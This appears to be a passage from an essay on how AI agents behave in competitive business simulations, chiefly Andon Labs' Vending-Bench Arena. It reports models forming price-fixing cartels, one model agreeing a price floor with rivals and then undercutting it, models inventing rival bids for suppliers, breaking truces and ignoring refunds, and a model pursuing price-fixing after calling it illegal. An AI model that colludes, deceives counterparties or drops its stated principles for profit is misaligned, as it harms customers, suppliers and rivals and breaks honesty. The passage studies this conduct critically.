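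Manipulation matters because competition rewards honest sellers only if buyers can recognise them. Suppose a restaurant learns that customers' agents always favour the longest description. It can then win business by lengthening its description instead of improving its food, and its rivals will have to copy it. *Institutional AI* reports a similar result from 2026, in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers lost out although nobody had agreed to harm them. *Magentic Marketplace* uses invented customers and businesses, so it is better suited to finding such weaknesses than to predicting how much real shoppers would lose because of them.

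### Rival vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which an agent manages a simulated machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. The agent starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

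Anthropic's models have repeatedly fixed prices in these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena in February 2026, according to Futurism. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing there. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it under the name "market stabilization".

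In July, Andon Labs had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, compete at selling drinks that each bought for $1.50. TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), reports that Sol persuaded the others not to sell for less than $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14. According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Customers benefit when cartel members undercut each other, although here the first undercut lowered the price by only a cent.

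Opus 5 was also dishonest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented rival bids to show suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds. The day after the July round, Anthropic said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. A low average rate of deception in a developer's tests evidently doesn't rule out dishonesty in a long contest for money.

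Comparing the Arena with the single-player test comes closest to testing directly what competition does. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena. But the Arena also gives the models more opportunity for misconduct, because they have rivals and can email them. Even a dishonest agent can't form a cartel without competitors. Researchers could separate the effect of competition from the effect of opportunity by letting models compete without email, or by letting them exchange messages while they run machines in different cities.

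The scoring probably encourages bad behaviour too. Only the final balance counts, and the simulation has little to match the courts and regulators that real businesses face. The models also knew that they were in a simulation. A person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work, and some of the models' lies may be similar. But a model might not reliably treat a real business differently, especially if it couldn't tell the business from a simulation.

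Models can sometimes win without cheating. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, so he had a reason to highlight it. The models behaved very differently under the same rules, which suggests that their training matters at least as much as the competition.

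The vending agents couldn't change the rules of the simulation or make money without customers, but a superintelligence might be able to do both. The agents' lies and broken promises are still relevant to superintelligence, because they show that some current models will drop a principle they have just stated when money is at stake.
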